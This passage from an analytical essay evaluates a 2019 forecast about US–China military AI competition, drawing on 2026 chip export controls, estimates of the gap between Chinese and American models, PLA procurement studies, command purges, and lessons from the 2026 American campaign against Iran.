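The loosening had little practical effect, at least at first. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The low number could reflect American caution or Chinese reluctance to buy.

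Other rules became stricter in the meantime. Chinese companies had found that they could use Nvidia chips they were not allowed to buy by renting time on them in other countries. At the end of May, BIS clarified that exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). On November 16 it announced a broader rule on sales to overseas data centers, which Derek Johnson (2026) described in the CyberScoop article *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo to train advanced models on American chips. Exporters now also need licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

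This rule fits the prediction even better than the 2022 controls do, because it is meant to prevent the training of advanced models, whatever their purpose. But China may not be the only reason for the rule. Derek Johnson connects it to growing concern about the use of AI for hacking and designing biological weapons.

*US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the rule came out in the week of Trump's planned visit, while his administration was divided over chip sales. Those divisions are a problem for any theory that treats "Washington" as having a single view of China. Some officials associate Nvidia chips with the PLA and others with exports, and policy depends on which side is prevailing at the time.

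### The race framing

Critics of the phrase "AI arms race" say it is inaccurate because states in an arms race build weapons mainly because their rivals do, whereas much of the investment in AI comes from companies looking for customers. The phrase may also do harm, since people who believe they are in a race are tempted to skip tests and to treat cooperation as losing.

Johnson acknowledges these objections in the handbook chapter. He writes that faster competition does not by itself amount to an arms race and, citing the ethicist Heather Roff, warns that calling it one can lead armed forces to adopt plans that make spirals and war more likely. He also quotes Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who insisted it was "strategic competition, not an arms race". But elsewhere in the chapter Johnson refers to "the global AI arms race" in his own voice.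 In an earlier article, *China and the US are racing to develop AI weapons* (2018), he had called China's program a new front in "an increasingly worrisome arms race".

So Johnson both describes the framing and repeats it. His 2019 introduction places the article within a literature that "reinforces the perception" of a Chinese threat. He can share Washington's alarm and still report it accurately, but sharing it makes him a less reliable guide to individual cases. For example, he presented a minority investment in Neurala that the Air Force had ignored as a Chinese victory over the Air Force.

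There was reason to worry. In his testimony Ray described a two-year Chinese hacking operation in which 123 of the 261 attacks investigators uncovered reportedly targeted American drone companies. Hackers also broke into QinetiQ North America, a supplier of military robots, and in April 2012 the PLA displayed a bomb-disposal robot that looked like one of QinetiQ's. In 2016 a woman in the United States pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign government. She had sent parts for underwater vehicles to China on behalf of people at a university there that does naval research.

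A real threat can still be exaggerated. During the "missile gap" scare, the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles, but far fewer than many Americans believed. Evidence of theft justifies better security at drone companies, but it does not show that China is about to overtake the United States or that every Chinese investor works for the PLA.

### The view from China

The last step in Johnson's argument, Beijing's reaction, needs Chinese evidence. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng 2025) examines Chinese-language scholarship on military AI. The scholars treat the American military as a model, and American success in AI is a major source of anxiety for them. Zeng finds that this anxiety has helped speed up China's ambitious plans. The scholars mostly discuss how to catch up with the United States, although many people in Washington believe China is already ahead.

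If both sides think they are behind, each has a reason to hurry, which is roughly how a security dilemma would look to the countries in it. But the Chinese scholars are anxious about American success, and the United States would continue to succeed even if it imposed no restrictions and never mentioned China. Washington could perhaps calm Beijing a little by changing its tone, but probably not much. The scholars also do not make policy, and some may praise the American military for the same reason that American generals warn about the Chinese one, to get more money for their own side.

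Ray's testimony includes an earlier example of the same reaction. Chinese analysts were convinced that the Third Offset was aimed at China, with good reason, since Defense Secretary Ashton Carter publicly called Russia and China America's "most stressing competitors". But the PLA's interest in defeating American drones predated the strategy. In a 2013 study of the X-47B, an experimental US Navy drone, Chinese researchers noted that it would fly back to base if it lost contact with its controllers, and they proposed jamming it.

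Chinese self-reliance in chips also has more than one cause. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply processors to Chinese supercomputing centers. A year later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, which used Chinese-made processors where its predecessor had used Intel ones. China had been developing its own processors for years, so the switch was probably not just a reaction to the refusal. Brown and Singh also describe a Chinese plan to invest $150 billion in semiconductors over ten years, which was under way well before the controls of October 2022. Those controls may have made the plan more urgent, but they cannot have caused it.

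## How far China's military AI has closed the gap since 2019

Johnson's claim about a narrowing gap could be true of AI models without being true of armed forces. To hit a moving American destroyer with the help of AI, the PLA needs a model that can pick the ship out of satellite images, and computers to run it on. It then has to buy a working system, connect it to real satellites and missiles, and get it to the units that would use it. An officer has to decide within minutes whether to believe the result, and someone needs the authority to fire. China could lead the world in image recognition and still miss the ship because a contract produced a prototype that no unit received, or because the officer waited for a superior to approve the shot.

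### Models and computing power

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of what AI models can do. By that index, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The comparison begins in 2023, so it does not show how wide the gap was when Johnson wrote.

Most estimates from 2026 fall within the same range. Epoch AI found that from January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, partly because of export controls and an American crackdown on copying.

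The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data. The problems the PLA needs to solve are not published in advance, so the larger figure is probably the better guide to military use.

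Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. These figures compare scores rather than time, and gaining a few points near the top of a scale can take months.

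An overall score can also hide a large weakness. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. By October, Kimi K3's successor ranked fourth on a general index, three points behind the best American model, and China's DeepSeek ranked second in a separate cybersecurity test, according to 박 (2026) in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격*. The two cybersecurity tests are not comparable, but the July result is still a poor guide to how Chinese models would perform in December.

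How China stays this close matters for Johnson's forecast, and one explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that it was not the only explanation and that Chinese labs had also become more efficient.

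tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore call the number of months the wrong thing to ask about, at least for anyone wondering what would happen if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, they separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it derives from the United States, through smuggled chips and espionage as well as distillation. A country that depends on copying can stay close to the leader but will find it hard to overtake, and it may fall back if the leader gets better at stopping the copying. The PLA has less reason to care where a model came from, since a distilled one may still read satellite images perfectly well.

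The gap in computing power is much wider. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to an article in Foreign Affairs. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad can use more than they control. Their larger share lets American companies train larger models and serve far more customers.

But a country's total supply of chips is a poor measure of what its military can do with AI. Chips used for online shopping services don't help the US Navy, and a Chinese headquarters running one model for a few dozen planners doesn't need a tenth of the world's supply. The American lead would matter more if armed forces ran thousands of AI agents around the clock and the Pentagon had secured enough chips to do so.

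### What the PLA buys and fields

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) put China three to 12 months behind the United States. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), he judged leading Chinese models good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment.

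The best public evidence on what the PLA is buying comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 with at least two contracts.

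Eleven of the 15 organizations with the most awards still came from the old defense industry, as state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the military. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations were what McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors, companies that do not report any state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. Civilian universities also won contracts, including one awarded to Beijing University of Technology for a prototype that helps a swarm of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

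This is good evidence that China can draw on civilian AI for military purposes, as Johnson's argument requires. It is weaker evidence that military-civil fusion caused the change, and McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it did. Many of the vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The study also leaves out classified contracts, which presumably include some of the most important work.

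The awards were small compared with the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. The 2,090 awards with a listed value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. An average award can pay for software or a prototype, but not a fleet of autonomous aircraft. State-owned companies remain shielded from competition for major weapons, so newcomers may be supplying components and experimental work while the state-owned companies still build the ships and missiles.

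The second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. It concentrates on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counteract American satellites, so the PLA is aiming AI at the strengths on which American command of the sea and space depends.

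In many requests, the PLA gave suppliers only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret the short deadlines and small budgets as signs that the PLA is experimenting and can let many projects fail. But many requests also required bidders to have been in business for three years, which excludes some of the most inventive companies. The PLA also wanted Nvidia and AMD chips, and DeepSeek models trained on American hardware, so some of its progress depends on American technology.

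A request for proposals shows what a military wants to buy. It does not show that anyone delivered the product, that it worked, or that a unit adopted it, and Probasco and colleagues do not claim that it does. An earlier study, CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), covered 59 articles in which Chinese officers, engineers and academics described obstacles to military AI. Those articles date from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT set off a wave of investment in language models, so they are useful mainly as a record of what worried Chinese experts soon after Johnson wrote.

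Evidence of finished systems is thinner. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed aerial and underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous jets designed to fly beside piloted ones. A parade shows that a vehicle exists, though not always that it can move under its own power, and reveals little about how well its software would cope with jamming.

China may already be ahead in cheap drones. The Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby market from which small military drones developed, and drones made in the United States often still contain Chinese parts. The Pentagon launched its Replicator program in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, but the program produced only hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027. The American lead in language models has not helped, because the country is short of factories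 and suppliers.

### Command and training

The most skeptical recent assessment of the PLA is *Peace Disease* (2026), by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and other countries who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. They conclude that China has improved almost across the board, but that equipment does not translate directly into fighting ability.

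AI might fix several of the weaknesses they describe. The PLA could struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing unplanned targets. It would probably also have trouble with joint operations, in which the army, navy, air force and rocket force fight together. Software could combine their data and suggest which unit should fire. However, a PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, and a faster recommendation would not resolve a disagreement between them.

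Corruption causes a more direct problem. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, maintenance books and evaluation reports. If a logistics model learns from records of repairs that never took place, it will send broken vehicles to the front. The PLA's lack of combat experience also leaves it short of other training data, such as the radar signatures of enemy weapons.

The authors examined weaknesses because they thought other studies dwelt too much on strengths, and many of their claims are about what could or would likely happen in a war. Other recent work is less dismissive of the PLA. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (US Army T2COM, 2026) calls the PLA a "learning adversary" that is rapidly improving through realistic exercises against dedicated opposing units. The German institute SWP thinks joint operations need both more training and a new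 generation of commanders (*The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*). Training can improve within a few years, but a new generation of commanders takes longer to develop, and purges can set it back.

Lim (2026) connects the purges with AI in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. He searched more than 145,000 articles published in the PLA's official newspaper between January 2018 and June 2026. The number stating that a human commander, not a machine, must have the last word when forces use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. This was mostly because the newspaper was writing more about AI, with 2,513 articles on the subject in 2025, up from 967 in 2018. The share of AI articles that included this statement rose from about 5% to about 6%.

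China was also running out of experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six officers Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only one remained, a specialist in party discipline who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's distrust of his commanders. In Lim's view, Xi removes them and hopes that machines will make up for the loss.

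Lim counted phrases in an official newspaper, which shows what the institution is willing to print rather than what its officers believe. But the procurement studies support part of his argument, since Probasco and colleagues also found that the PLA wants decision aids partly to compensate for weak officers. This may be the hardest use of AI to get right, because the officers who most need the help are the least able to check it. A weak officer is more likely than a good one to accept a recommendation without noticing that it rests on an old satellite photograph.

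### The Iran conflict and the American lead

Two articles in Foreign Affairs reached different conclusions about the American position. Scharre, a CNAS scholar, argued in *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) that drones and AI are ending the technological dominance the US military has relied on. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) that the United States still has critical advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience.

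Scharre's main example is the 39-day American campaign against Iran, from February 28 to April 8, 2026. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. When Scharre wrote, the Iranian government was still in place and tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

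His point about cost is hard to dispute. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much as an Iranian Shahed drone, which costs about $35,000, or less by some estimates. The United States used roughly half its Patriot missiles. Cheaper defenses exist, including the Merops interceptor, at around $15,000, but the military does not yet have enough of them.

The case offers much less evidence about AI. By Scharre's account, missiles destroyed an E-3 early warning aircraft worth $300 million and struck five refueling planes, and Iran needed no advanced AI for that. The notable use of AI was American. Planners used language models in the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to rank targets and assemble strikes, sometimes while aircraft were already in the air. This is close to the dynamic targeting that Jones and colleagues expect the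 PLA to find difficult. The United States had better AI than Iran and used it in combat, but did not achieve its aims.

The conflict also does not show China catching up. Iran is far poorer than China and does not make leading AI models. If Iran can damage American bases, that most likely shows that cheap precision weapons have spread to many states, which is closer to Johnson's expectation about smaller powers than to his forecast about China. The notice for an interview with Scharre, *The End of American Military Dominance?* (2026), pairs Iran with Ukraine, which has repeatedly thwarted a different great power, Russia.

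Scharre describes Chinese and American AI as essentially at parity and expects China's military to have models equal to those used against Iran within months. But he adds that every other military and nonstate group will have them too. That may reduce the American lead over China, but it also reduces China's lead over Vietnam or Taiwan.

He also thinks adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. He cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars between 1956 and 1992 and found that the opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Most of those wars had a winner anyway, so something other than newer equipment must often have decided them. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about who would win a war from a Chinese model's seven-month lag.

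Scharre therefore agrees with Bresnick and his colleagues more than the titles suggest. They too think the outcome depends on which military can put AI to use faster, and they expect China's rapid experiments to keep the gap narrow. Their article appeared on March 2, two days after the Iran campaign began, so it could not cover what followed. Scharre regards American computing power as an advantage worth protecting with export controls, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that the United States has no discernible advantage in emerging technologies.

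The American advantages that Bresnick and colleagues list matter militarily only if the armed forces can use them. American companies employ many of the best AI engineers, but after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, more than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. Combat experience is a more convincing advantage, because American crews and planners, unlike their Chinese counterparts, have fought recently. But much of that experience comes from wars in which the United States controlled the air and its bases were fairly safe, and Iran has shown that the bases no longer are.

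China would benefit from the same weakness in a war near its own coast. It could launch far more missiles and drones than Iran did, and the American stockpile will take years to refill. But to invade Taiwan, Chinese ships would have to cross roughly a hundred miles of open water. Taiwan could try to sink them with drone boats and anti-ship missiles, as Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, did to 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.
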